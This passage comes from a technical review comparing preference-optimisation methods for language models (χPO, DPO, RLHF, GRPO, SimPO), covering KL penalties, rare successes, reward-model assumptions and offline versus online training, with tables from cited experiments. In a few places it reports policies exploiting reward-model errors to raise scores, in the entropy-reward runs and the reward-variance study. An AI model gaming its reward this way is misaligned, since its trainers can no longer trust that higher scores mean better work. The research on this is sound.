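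In return, χPO needs the stored data to cover only the policy that the trainer hopes to match. If the reference also generates that policy's responses fairly often, the data are enough to train a policy that performs comparably well, whatever other policies the network could represent. Huang and colleagues prove that DPO lacks this guarantee, and that adding a likelihood term for the winning response, as *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* does, is not enough in general.

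Their experiment used a 1-billion-parameter model on the same summarisation data, with GPT-4o as the judge:

| β | Passes over the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally at the usual setting, shown in the first row. χPO's advantage is that it tolerates a weak penalty and long training, but it does so by limiting how far it raises the probability of rare responses, which is a drawback when successes are rare. With rewards between 0 and R, its optimal policy makes a response at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as the reference does, whereas the KL penalty allows up to e^(R/β) times. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, those limits are about 11 and 22,000.

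For the programmer at p = 0.001, the best success rate at β = 0.1 is therefore 0.009 under χPO's penalty and 0.96 under the KL penalty. Reaching a success rate of 0.5 under χPO's penalty requires a β of about 0.002, and the required β shrinks in proportion to p rather than with its logarithm. On a single pass/fail task the trainer could lower β, since either penalty raises the probability of every passing program by the same factor. The problem arises when one β is used for a whole training set. At β = 0.1, the success rate under χPO's penalty can rise above 99.9% on a task with p = 0.5 but barely rises on the task with p = 0.001.

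Keeping the policy close to its reference makes sense when it learns from stored comparisons. A dataset sampled from the reference contains few of the responses that the reference rarely writes, so estimates of their quality are poor. This caution makes much less sense when a verifier can check each rare response directly. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) adds that the KL penalty performs worse than the chi-squared penalty in the worst case, but that the two differ little as long as the policy cannot move far from the reference. When successes are rare, the policy has to move far from it.

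Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, object that χPO's guarantee assumes that the reference policy generated the stored responses. This is false for UltraFeedback, which includes responses from GPT-4, and for any dataset with repairs by human programmers. They instead train several DPO models on separate parts of the data and favour responses to which all of them give a high probability. This beat DPO on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. It could make results worse when successes are rare, because if a working repair appears in only one stored pair, only one of the models trains on it, and the others may give it too low a probability for the method to favour it.

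### Removing, resetting or replacing the reference

As β approaches zero, p* approaches 1 for any p above zero, so dropping the penalty, as DAPO and Dr. GRPO do, removes the ceiling. DAPO's gains on AIME 2024 show that a model trained on a verifier's scores can do well without the penalty, but they don't show that the penalty would have made the model worse.

With a learned reward model, the evidence is less encouraging. Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) is an offline method that removes the reference from DPO. It scores each response by its average log-probability per token and trains the policy to score the preferred response above the rejected one by a fixed margin. Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, show that the core of SimPO follows from rewarding the policy for entropy, or variety, instead of penalising its distance from a reference. The averaging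 and the margin are practical additions, not part of the derivation. Rewarding entropy is equivalent to using a reference that makes every string of tokens equally likely, and under that reference the probability of producing a working program is far below one in a thousand.

SimPO works well on stored pairs, so Çağatan and Akgün tried the same entropy reward online, on the summarisation task with models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, all three soon exploited the reward model, whatever the weight on entropy. With a KL penalty, the two larger models stayed stable at that rate. At 10⁻⁷, the smallest model improved about as much with the entropy weight set to zero as with the entropy reward, so its stability came from the smaller steps rather than the entropy reward. The 2.8-billion-parameter model failed even at 5 × 10⁻⁸. These were single runs, and the odd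 result for the middle size may be due to chance, but they still suggest that much of SimPO's stability comes from its fixed dataset.

A trainer can also keep the penalty and move the reference, replacing it now and then with the current policy. Each reset lets training multiply the odds by e^(1/β) again. If training reached the optimum every time, k rounds at β would give the same policy as one round at β/k. At β = 0.2, the programmer that started at p = 0.001 would reach 0.13 in the first round and 0.96 after one reset. At β = 1, it would pass 0.5 in the seventh round. The penalty therefore limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total. Xu and colleagues list a reference that slowly tracks the policy among the changes that most improved PPO.

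Resetting the reference becomes risky when the policy also generates its own training data. Chen and colleagues prove that IPO and DPO can fail in two ways in such a loop if the updates are aggressive and most of the data come from the current policy. The policy can oscillate forever when preferences are cyclic (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), or collapse onto a single response when they form a clear ranking. Slower resets and some data from outside the loop can prevent both failures.

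A verifier's scores cannot produce cyclic preferences, but the policy can still collapse when successes are rare. In theory, a reset leaves the relative odds among working programs unchanged, but in practice a batch may contain only one success, and the update then favours that program over all the unsampled working ones. Resetting the reference at that point copies this bias into it, and the penalty then keeps the policy favouring that program.

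## Checking what the methods assume about labels and reward models

On paper, RLHF and DPO have the same best policy, the reference policy reweighted by reward. They are sure to reach it only if the labels and the networks meet four conditions:

| Assumption | Methods that rely on it | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Choices follow the Bradley-Terry model | RLHF, DPO | Collect repeated judgements of the same responses and check that the log-odds add up |
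| Preferences are transitive | RLHF, DPO | Look for cycles in the same judgements |
| The reward model can express the true reward | RLHF | Add data and enlarge the network, and see whether accuracy on new pairs still rises |
| The policy can express the best policy | RLHF, DPO | Train a larger policy, or more of its layers, on the same feedback |

GRPO with an accurate verifier relies only on the last condition, because it does not have to infer a reward from choices.

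### Testing the labels

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds of a choice equal the difference between two rewards, so log-odds add up along a chain of comparisons. If annotators choose A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, both odds are 4 to 1. The model then predicts that they choose A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94% of the time. Suppose instead that annotators guess at random in 40% of comparisons, whichever pair they see, and recognise the better response in the rest. They will choose the better response 80% of the time for all three pairs, which no set of rewards can fit exactly. The closest fit predicts 73% for the two neighbouring pairs and 87% for A against C.

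Collecting a hundred judgements of each pair would expose this failure, but Lee and colleagues estimate that an expert comparison costs 10 to 30 dollars, so judging the three pairs in one such triple would cost 3,000 to 9,000 dollars. A cheaper check needs only one judgement per pair. Among new pairs for which the reward model predicts a 94% preference, annotators should choose the favoured response about 94% of the time. If they choose it less often, the cause may be the Bradley-Terry formula or an overfitted reward model, and this check does not distinguish between the two.

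The exact shape of the curve matters less. The Thurstone-Mosteller model, an older alternative, replaces the logistic function with the cumulative normal distribution. It predicts 95% for A against C in the first example, and telling the two models apart would take more than a thousand judgements of that pair. Shi and colleagues note that their comparison of RLHF and DPO, described below, extends to such models.

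Intransitive preferences are a more serious problem. Suppose three annotators compare three working programs. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Each annotator is consistent, but as a group they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by two votes to one. To match these preferences, a reward model would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three programs the same reward, as if nobody had any preference. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) warns that differences between raters often produce such cycles, and suggests models that judge two responses together instead of scoring each one.

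Even when the Bradley-Terry model holds exactly, fitting a reward model to annotators' choices differs from maximising reward. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) compares the two gradients. Let Δ* be the true difference in reward between two responses and Δ the learned one. The policy's objective corrects errors in proportion to Δ* − Δ, but the fit to choices corrects them in proportion to σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ). If the true difference is 1 and the learned one is −1, the error in reward is 2 and σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) is 0.46. If the true difference is 5 and the learned one is 3, the error in reward is still 2, but σ(Δ*) − σ(Δ) is only 0.04, because annotators would choose the better response nearly every time whether the difference was 5 or 3.

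Feng and colleagues compensate by changing which pairs annotators see. For some pairs, they draw one response from a version of the policy shifted towards high implicit reward and the other from a version shifted away from it. The responses in these pairs differ more in implicit reward, and the fit to annotators' choices is too weak when those differences are large. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this sampling method reduced the labelling and computing needed for iterative DPO by more than 40%. The correction is approximate and gets worse when the rewards are large or the current fit is poor.

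### When a network cannot express what it has to learn

Shi and colleagues study what happens when a network is too limited to represent its target. They assume unlimited preference pairs and perfect optimisation, and they judge each method by the average true reward minus the KL penalty. One of their examples has three possible responses. We can think of these as a program that uses a loop, a program that uses recursion, and a muddled mixture of the two. The first two pass and score 1, while the mixture fails and scores 0. The reference policy produces each response a third of the time, and β is 0.1.

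Now suppose that the policy has a single parameter, which shifts probability between the loop and the recursion, and that the log-probability of the mixture is always the average of theirs. With the true rewards, the best setting under RLHF's objective is almost fully to one side, where the policy writes one of the two working programs nearly every time. DPO leaves the parameter in the middle, where the policy fails a third of the time. The pair in which the loop beats the mixture pushes the parameter towards the loop, the pair in which the recursion beats the mixture pushes it equally far towards the recursion, and the pair of two working programs pushes it towards the middle. Changing β or the size of the rewards does not alter this result, and neither does collecting new pairs, even when the trainer chooses them by the method of Feng and colleagues.

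If the dial limits the reward model instead, the result reverses. The reward model must score the mixture halfway between the two working programs, so its best fit gives all three the same score. RLHF then has nothing to optimise and stays at the reference policy. DPO has no separate reward model, so it can fit the preferences exactly and reach the best policy. The values of the objective are:

| What the dial limits | RLHF | DPO | General result |
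|---|---|---|---|
| Neither network | 0.96 | 0.96 | Equal |
| The policy | 0.89 | 0.67 | RLHF at least as good |
| The reward model | 0.67 | 0.96 | DPO at least as good |
| Both networks | 0.67 | 0.67 | Equal if both have the same limits, otherwise no fixed order |

RLHF and offline DPO tie in the last row because they fit the same family of rewards to the same pairs. Online DPO can do better than both. In a second example, the rewards are 24 for the loop, 12 for the recursion and 0 for the mixture, β is 1, and the dial can turn only part of the way. Two of the three possible pairs move the dial towards the loop, but the pair in which the recursion beats the mixture moves it back. Offline DPO trains on all three pairs equally often, and its policy writes the loop 59% of the time. In online DPO, the pair that moves the dial back becomes rarer as the policy improves, and the final policy writes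 the loop 87% of the time. Online DPO needs new labels for this, but a trainer who had those labels could also use them to refit the reward model in RLHF.

For the programmer with a test suite, the reward is exact, so only the first two rows apply. Those rows are a reason to prefer scores when the policy is a small model or most of its layers are frozen. But they compare the results each method would reach with unlimited data, and a policy that passes the tests once in a thousand attempts may never reach those results.

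### The GPT-2 experiments

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 large, a language model with 774 million parameters. They used an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward. To weaken the policy, they froze the first half of its layers. To weaken the reward model, they trained only its last layer block and its output. They ran each experiment three times.

RLHF did better than DPO when it used the true reward and the policy was weakened. DPO did better when the reward model was weakened, whether or not the policy was weakened too. When neither was limited, RLHF moved ahead of DPO as the scale of the rewards increased from 0.4 to 4, as expected from the approximation that links online DPO to the true objective.

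The results match the theory, but the set-up differs from ordinary practice. The DPO runs were online and used exact preference probabilities, calculated from the true reward for every new pair. In the test with a weak reward model, DPO therefore had unlimited access to the true preferences, while RLHF had to use a poor approximation of the true reward. The RLHF runs also replaced PPO with a more stable method that fits reward differences by squared error. Because all the labels came from a scoring model, they were transitive and followed the Bradley-Terry formula by construction, so the experiments cannot show how either method performs when real annotators violate those assumptions.

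Shi and colleagues also use their theory to explain two earlier results that seem to conflict. Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO paper reported that DPO beat PPO, but its reward model started from GPT-2 large and was trained for only three passes over the data. Xu and colleagues later found that PPO did better when the reward signal was perfect. This explanation is plausible, though the two papers also differ in other ways.

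### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

A policy writes one token at a time, so to follow the best policy it has to know how promising each unfinished response is. Shi and colleagues write the best policy's probability for the next token as the reference's probability multiplied by e^(q/β) and rescaled. Here q is the reward if the response is complete, and otherwise a kind of average over all the ways in which the reference might continue. For a pass/fail task it works out as

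q = β · log( 1 − s + s · e^(1/β) )

where s is the chance that the reference will finish this partial program correctly. With β = 0.1, q is 0 for a hopeless beginning, 0.31 if the reference would succeed once in a thousand attempts, and 0.77 if it would succeed once in ten. A reward model only has to recognise whether a finished program is good.

DPO has to learn q from the labelled pairs. RLHF's policy also has to learn q, but it can use any number of its own responses, which the reward model scores without further labels. The advantage of a reward model is therefore greatest when labels are scarce.

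Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, express the same advantage by counting parameters. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features, and that the policy's log-probabilities depend in the same way on d_P features. With n labelled pairs, the shortfall from the highest possible average reward is of this order:

- **RLHF:** β · K + √(d_R/n)
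- **DPO:** β · K + d_P/(β · n)

K is the KL divergence of the best unpenalised policy from the reference policy. The full bounds also contain the coverage factors explained in the previous section. If β is √(d_P/n), the last term for DPO becomes √(d_P/n), and the two methods then differ mainly in how many parameters they have to learn. With 100,000 pairs, a reward with 1,000 features and a policy with 10,000, the last terms are 0.10 for RLHF and 0.32 for DPO.

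Rare successes make K larger. The closest policy to the reference that always passes has a K of log(1/p), which is 0.7 at p = 0.5 and 6.9 at p = 0.001. In this theory, RLHF can remove the first term by setting β to zero, but doing so in DPO would make the second term infinite. If DPO uses the best β for each task, its bound is about three times as large at p = 0.001 as at p = 0.5, reaching 1.7 with the numbers above. That bound is uninformative because the score never exceeds 1.

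The comparison changes if the reward model cannot represent the true reward. RLHF then has an additional error that more data cannot remove, while the corresponding error for DPO shrinks if the trainer lowers β as the dataset grows. A trainer can check for this limitation by comparing reward models of different sizes. If the smaller model's accuracy on new pairs stops rising as data are added, but a larger model does better, the smaller one was too limited. If both level off at the same accuracy, the cause may be disagreement between annotators.

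Counting parameters does not explain why RLHF often does better when the reward model is as large as the policy. Swamy and colleagues prove that if the two networks can express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO have the same solutions under idealised conditions. A reward model cannot add information to the labels, and neither can sampling from the policy. Yet their experiments on summarising Reddit posts show a consistent difference. They trained a reward model and a DPO policy from the same checkpoint on the same human preferences. They then sampled 25 summaries for each prompt, let the reward model pick the best and worst, and trained on those pairs with the same DPO loss. GPT-4o compared the results with summaries written by people:

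| Training | Win rate, 1.4 billion parameters | Win rate, 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Reward model, then online DPO from the supervised model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward model, then online DPO from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

With twice the training time, offline DPO on the smaller model reached only 52.2%, so extra training does not explain the whole difference.

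Swamy and colleagues attribute the gap to summaries being easier to judge than to write. Large networks tend to need fewer examples to learn simple functions than complicated ones, even when they can express both. A reward model therefore learns a fairly simple rule for judging summaries, and the second stage considers only policies that are best under some simple rule, whereas DPO has to search among all policies. In support, they report that a 1.4-billion-parameter reward model chose among summaries from a 6.9-billion-parameter policy about as well as a reward model of the policy's own size, while making the policy larger improved the results.

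They then tested two tasks in which judging should be no easier than writing. For two-word summaries, the win rate was 21.9% with offline DPO and 23.2% after a further online round. When the score was word overlap with a hidden reference summary, offline DPO reached 0.354 and the online round 0.352. The gap nearly disappeared in both cases, as predicted. But the second result may also be explained by a poor reward model. Without access to the reference summary, the model may judge overlap badly, which would keep it from helping the policy even if judging were easier than writing.

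Programming with a test suite is an extreme case of this gap, because the tests replace the learned judge. Swamy and colleagues and Nika and colleagues both expect a larger difference on tasks with many steps, where a policy has to plan but the rule for judging the result can stay simple. Neither paper tests this on language models.

### How much few relevant features help

Shi and colleagues prove that a reward can be easier to learn even if the reward model and the policy have the same number of parameters. In this theorem, mentioned earlier, a "sparse" reward is one for which few features are relevant (k out of d), not one for which successes are rare.

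The task has responses of two tokens. The reward for the first token depends on only k features, but the authors choose the features of the second token so that the value of continuing depends on all d features of the first. A reward model can learn the two parts separately, so it has only k unknown numbers to find for the first token. The policy has to choose the first token with the continuation in mind, so it needs all d. After n comparisons, the squared error in reward differences is of this order:

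- **Reward model:** k · log d / n
- **DPO:** d / n

In practice, a typical width for the last layer of a language model is d = 4,096. Shi and colleagues cite measurements in which 4.2% to 7.5% of features mattered, which would make k between 172 and 307. The natural logarithm of 4,096 is 8.3, so k · log d is between about 1,430 and 2,560. Ignoring constants, DPO's error is only 1.6 to 2.9 times as large as the reward model's. The sharper rate k · log(d/k) / n from Yao and colleagues gives a ratio of 5 to 7.5. Both calculations leave out constants that could easily outweigh ratios of this size.

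The measured percentages are also uncertain because they depend partly on the method and the amount of data. Yao and colleagues obtained them by training only the last layer of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with 2,048 features. They added an ℓ1 penalty, which penalises the sum of the absolute weights and sets many weights to exactly zero. As they increased the number of comparisons from 800 to 3,200 and weakened the penalty accordingly, the share of non-zero weights on one dataset rose from 4.5% to 7.5%, and it may not have stopped rising. The penalty improved accuracy by at least 3% when they trained only the last layer, but by only 0.9% when they trained the whole network.

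Achieving the theorem's rate of k · log d / n also requires searching every possible set of k features, and for k = 172 there are more than 10³⁰⁰ of them. The practical alternative is the ℓ1 penalty, for which Shi and colleagues prove only the slower rate √(k · log d / n). Their proof that DPO can do no better than d/n applies once n is at least about d², or 17 million comparisons. At that point the error bound for the ℓ1 penalty is 38 to 51 times d/n, so the theorem does not establish that a practical reward model beats DPO. Yao and colleagues prove a faster rate for the ℓ1 penalty, but under a condition on the data that this task does not meet.

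Experiments support the conclusion more strongly than the theorem does. Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 large on 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, either as an ordinary reward model or with DPO, and compared how well each had learned the preferences. The reward model made better use of limited data for both overall-quality and safety labels. They did not force the reward model to use few features, so the experiment shows that reward models can need fewer labels, but not that sparsity is the reason.

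### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

A reward model can rank every pair of responses correctly and still work poorly for training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this by reward variance, the variance of the model's scores over the policy's own responses to a prompt. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. Accuracy depends only on which response scores higher, but the policy gradient also depends on the size of the difference. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, the gradient is close to zero.

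They prove that the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to the variance to the power −1/3. The bound holds for every reward model, including a perfect one such as a verifier on a hard task. The verifier's scores have a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and 0.001 at p = 0.001. Its accuracy is perfect in both cases, but the bound on training time is 6.3 times as high in the second. The actual slowdown can be much worse. For the one-parameter policy used earlier, the gradient is also p(1 − p), so it is 250 times smaller at p = 0.001.

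To test the theory, Razin and colleagues treated a strong existing reward model as the truth and used it to label pairs. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of responses from the policy and responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth ranked everything correctly but had compressed scores. They put all the scores on a common scale and used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with RLOO, the leave-one-out method described earlier. Some of the measurements were:

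| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on stored responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's responses | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from each source | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on stored responses | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, compressed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training with a reward model that ranked outputs perfectly but compressed their scores raised the true reward much more slowly than training with less accurate reward models. For the first couple of passes over the data, one of the learned reward models worked better than training on the true reward directly. After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. Its correlation with accuracy alone was negative, partly because the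 experiment deliberately included the perfect but compressed reward model, and there were only a few models to compare.

High variance also does not guarantee that a reward model will be a good one to train against. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the lowest score on RewardBench, a standard accuracy test, had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised its own scores the most, but training against some of the others raised the true reward more. The best reward model also differed between policies, because a reward model may distinguish between one policy's usual responses but not another's. Early in training, policies trained on the learned reward models did better than those trained on the true reward, but they lost this lead with longer training as they began to exploit the reward models' errors.

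A trainer should therefore test a reward model on the responses it will have to score. This means sampling several responses to each training prompt from the current policy, measuring how far apart their scores are, and having people label some of the pairs. Of the five learned models, the one trained only on stored responses was the most accurate on stored pairs but the least accurate on the policy's own responses, and it was poor at improving the policy.

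Compressed scores matter less in GRPO, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the compression. The division enlarges errors in the scores just as much, so it helps only if the reward model still ranks responses with nearly equal scores correctly. Online DPO uses only which response scored higher, not by how much.

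## Choosing between stored pairs and fresh samples

Stored pairs are produced and labelled once, so training never has to wait for the policy to generate responses. Fresh sampling takes time at every step, and at p = 0.001 nearly all of that time goes into failures. Stored pairs can also contain successes that the policy would almost never produce. Despite these apparent advantages, stored pairs did very badly in the best-known experiment on tasks this hard.

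### Competitive programming

Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on two collections of competition problems, APPS and the harder CodeContests, with test cases as the verifier. They began with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate known solutions. Their largest model, with 34 billion parameters, then solved 0.9% of CodeContests problems within ten attempts and 12.0% within 1,000. If all the problems were equally hard, the probability p that a single attempt succeeds would be about 0.0009, and the model would solve 59% of the problems within 1,000 attempts. It solved far fewer, so p must have been well above average on a few problems and close to zero on most.

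From there they compared three methods. PPO trained the model on programs it generated, with a reward of 10 if all tests passed and 0 otherwise. Offline DPO used the correct and incorrect programs included in CodeContests. Iterative DPO used programs sampled from the model. On APPS, they sampled five programs per problem, and when all five failed, which happened often, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen response.

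| Training (34 billion parameters) | CodeContests | APPS, introductory | APPS, interview | APPS, competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 15.2% | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| Offline DPO | 0.0% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Iterative DPO | 3.2% | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| PPO | 22.4% | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

The APPS columns give the share of problems solved within five attempts. For CodeContests, the model generated 1,000 programs per problem, ran them on the public example tests and submitted ten to the hidden tests.

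After one pass over the stored pairs, the offline DPO model wrote meaningless fragments of code. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the difference between the stored programs and those the model would write itself. In their test on APPS with a 13-billion-parameter model, DPO averaged 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model and 12.8% when it started from the supervised one, whose programs are closer to those in the dataset. PPO scored 13.8% and 15.1% from the same starting points. DPO allows this kind of failure because its loss can decrease while probability moves to responses that appear in no pair.

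Iterative DPO made the model worse even though it used the model's own programs. One possible reason is that every pair on a hard problem compares a stored human solution with one of the model's failed programs. The policy can learn to tell the two apart by style without learning what makes a program correct.

The comparison is very uneven, though. PPO trained for sixteen passes over the problems, and its result comes from the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. DPO trained for only one pass because even that had made the model worse. PPO's reward of 10 with β = 0.1 also restrains the policy only as much as a reward of 1 with β = 0.01 would. This difference in restraint is unlikely to explain DPO's failure, since DPO's average on APPS stayed between 12.0% and 12.6% when its β was changed from 0.05 to 0.2.

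PPO also needed careful tuning. With batches of 64 programs, a fixed reference and no normalisation of advantages, it cut the score on introductory APPS problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. On CodeContests, this version solved more problems within ten attempts than the supervised model (4.3% against 0.9%) but fewer within 1,000 (7.7% against 12.0%). Normalising the advantages, using batches of 512 and slowly updating the reference towards the policy raised PPO's solve rate within 1,000 attempts to 21.4%. Larger batches matter more when successes are rare. If each program succeeds with probability p = 0.001, a batch of 64 contains at least one success 6% of the time, and a batch of 512 does so 40% of the time. Even the tuned version did not help the 7-billion-parameter model, whose score on introductory APPS problems went from 30.0% to 29.4%.

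### The same loss on old and new responses

The programming experiment changed the loss, the source of the responses and the amount of training at the same time. To measure the effect of fresh responses, an experiment has to keep the loss the same and change only where the responses come from or when they are generated.

The DPO runs of Lanchantin and colleagues come close to this. Fresh responses added five points on Math500, and they found a similar result on open-ended instructions. For the latter, they took 1,000 prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT, scored the policy's responses with a reward model, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The table shows accuracy on unseen problems from NuminaMath, their mathematics training collection, and scores on two open-instruction benchmarks judged by GPT-4o.

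| Training | New weights for the generator | NuminaMath | AlpacaEval | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 33.9% | 32.0% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | never | 36.4% | 39.4% | 38.2 |
| Semi-online DPO | every 10 steps | 39.4% | 61.1% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | every step | 39.6% | 62.8% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | every step | 38.8% | 59.1% | 54.3 |

The starting model wrote the offline pairs itself, unlike the stored solutions in CodeContests, so they differed from the policy's own responses only because the policy had changed since. That alone lowered the AlpacaEval score by 23 points. But the responses don't have to be perfectly fresh. On Math500, updating the generator every 100 steps gave 58.9%, and updating it at every step gave 58.7%. A trainer can therefore generate responses for many steps in parallel, which saves a lot of waiting with large models. On the open instructions, however, an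 interval of 100 steps was too unstable to use.

On mathematics, the online and semi-online versions also replaced the reference policy with the current policy whenever the generator got new weights, while the offline version kept the original. Some of the gain may come from this difference. On the open instructions, every version kept the original reference and the same β, so the gap there is better evidence that fresh responses help.

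On mathematics, the reference model had to be replaced regularly. When it was kept fixed, online DPO's responses kept getting shorter and validation scores fell. At the start of training, the model's short answers were correct more often than its long ones, so in the unstable run it learned to write extremely short ones. With regular replacement, responses slowly grew longer instead. This is a little surprising, because a moving reference restrains the policy less than a fixed one. On the open instructions, responses also grew longer, because the reward model gave higher scores to long responses.

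Xu and colleagues also found that fresh pairs helped on a task where successes were common. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to avoid unsafe answers. After DPO on stored pairs, 71.8% of its answers were safe. Four rounds of DPO on newly generated pairs, labelled by a reward model, raised this to 99.9%, matching PPO, but the answers were still much less helpful than PPO's.

In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) ran DPO, KTO and GRPO both offline and online on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Both versions used the same prompts, labelling reward model and number of examples, but the offline responses came from other models. For each loss, the online version's win rate was 1.3 to 1.6 times the offline version's.

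They then closed this gap without any fresh responses by changing each loss in two ways. They moved the reference to the previous step's policy at every step, and they clipped each token's probability ratio to between 0.22 and 4.48 before it entered the loss. The moving reference accounted for most of the improvement. The ordinary online runs also had a moving reference and the offline runs did not, so the reference may explain part of the apparent advantage of fresh data. It cannot explain all of it, because Lanchantin and colleagues found a large gap on open instructions with the reference fixed throughout.

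The method also needs stored responses to which the model already assigns fairly high probability. Training on the least likely quarter of the data, in which the average token had a probability of roughly 36% to 70%, gave significantly worse results. If the policy almost never repairs a particular function, a human programmer's repair of it may well fall into that quarter.

On mathematics, Liu and colleagues had a 1.5-billion-parameter model generate responses once every 64 steps, producing 64 times as many each time. This made ordinary GRPO significantly worse. With their two changes, it reached 59.3%, the same as fully online GRPO, but the reference model now had to be updated only every 12 to 24 steps, because updating it at every step made training collapse.

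When a model has little room to improve, fresh responses may mainly prevent damage. *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training* (2026) starts from a model that already solved 94.0% of GSM8K. GRPO on stored responses lowered this to 87.3%, while online GRPO kept it at 93.7%. Offline DPO also avoided the drop, scoring 94.2%, but it used a learning rate ten times smaller and about a fortieth of the data.

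### Different losses on the same data

With fresh responses, the choice between scores and comparisons seems to matter much less. In the table above, online DPO is ahead of GRPO on two of the three tests and behind on the third. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, it is ahead on both instruction benchmarks. Offline DPO comes last among the trained models regardless of the judge.

Lanchantin and colleagues tried several other losses on mathematics. Using every pair of a right and a wrong answer instead of one random pair made no substantial difference, nor did adding GRPO's loss to DPO's. Adding a likelihood term for the chosen answer did not help. GRPO scored 55.7% on Math500 with four responses per group, 58.1% with eight and 57.6% with twelve. The comparisons between DPO and GRPO reflect different settings as well as different losses, since β was 0.1 for DPO and 0.001 for GRPO.

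Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put eight algorithms through the same training code on four sizes of Qwen 2.5. All were trained and tested on GSM8K. Some of the results were:

| Training | 0.5 billion | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 31.2% | 10.7% | 75.8% |
| Supervised | 34.0% | 54.4% | 18.4% | 76.4% |
| Offline DPO | 34.0% | 49.1% | 14.4% | 83.9% |
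| SimPO | 26.1% | 38.7% | 6.9% | 85.8% |
| Online GRPO | 32.5% | 58.0% | not run | not run |

SimPO moves from last place to first as the models get larger, and Li concludes that rankings reverse with scale. But online training needed two GPUs per run, and Li did not run it on the two larger models. The reversal therefore applies only to offline methods, and the table does not show whether GRPO would have kept its lead at 7 billion parameters.

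Formatting also explains much of the reversal. The scores above count an answer only if it has the required format. With a more lenient grader, the supervised 7-billion-parameter model gains 3.9 points and the SimPO model loses 4.9, which puts them at 80.3% and 80.9%. Formatting explains the odd scores at 3 billion parameters too, where the untrained model gets 62.9% with the lenient grader. A bug also made supposedly independent runs use the data in the same order, so many were exact copies. Li fixed this and repeated the runs at 1.5 billion parameters and some at 3 billion, but each 7-billion-parameter score in effect comes from a single run.

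The most reliable comparison with online training is therefore the one at 1.5 billion parameters, where GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points over three runs each. This gap reflects both the different loss and the use of fresh data. Fresh data alone does not guarantee a high score, since two other versions of GRPO scored only 39.6% and 5.2% at this size. The lead nearly disappeared on the harder MATH problems, where the same models scored 26.6% after GRPO and 26.5% after DPO.

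Li's test of the loss alone is more convincing. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 DPO variants, and none was significantly better than ordinary DPO after correction for multiple comparisons. SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. Five runs are too few to rule out modest gains, and the best variant averaged 4.1 points more than DPO. Still, better responses would probably help more than a new loss.

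### Long agent tasks

Fresh samples take much more time and money when each attempt involves dozens of steps and outside services. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter agent to answer difficult questions by searching the web. They used GRPO for 50 steps, with 128 tasks per step and eight attempts at each task. The searches cost about 350 dollars, and each step took 20 to 30 minutes on 64 GPUs. The run produced 51,200 attempts in about a day. With a success probability of p = 0.001 per attempt, about 51 of them would have succeeded.

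OffSeeker uses no fresh samples during training. It first learns to imitate 33,000 successful attempts, most of them collected with stronger models, and then trains with DPO on 21,000 pairs. The supervised model attempted each task several times, and another language model scored the attempts for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. Matching the two best attempts with the two worst gave up to four pairs per task.

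Zhou and colleagues compare the result with WebExplorer, another group's agent of the same size, which had online reinforcement learning:

| Benchmark | OffSeeker, supervised | OffSeeker, then DPO | WebExplorer, online |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6% | 51.5% | 47.6% |
| BrowseComp, Chinese | 24.2% | 26.6% | 31.8% |
| BrowseComp, English | 10.6% | 12.8% | 14.6% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 11.7% | 13.8% | 12.4% |
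| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0% | 49.0% | 53.0% |
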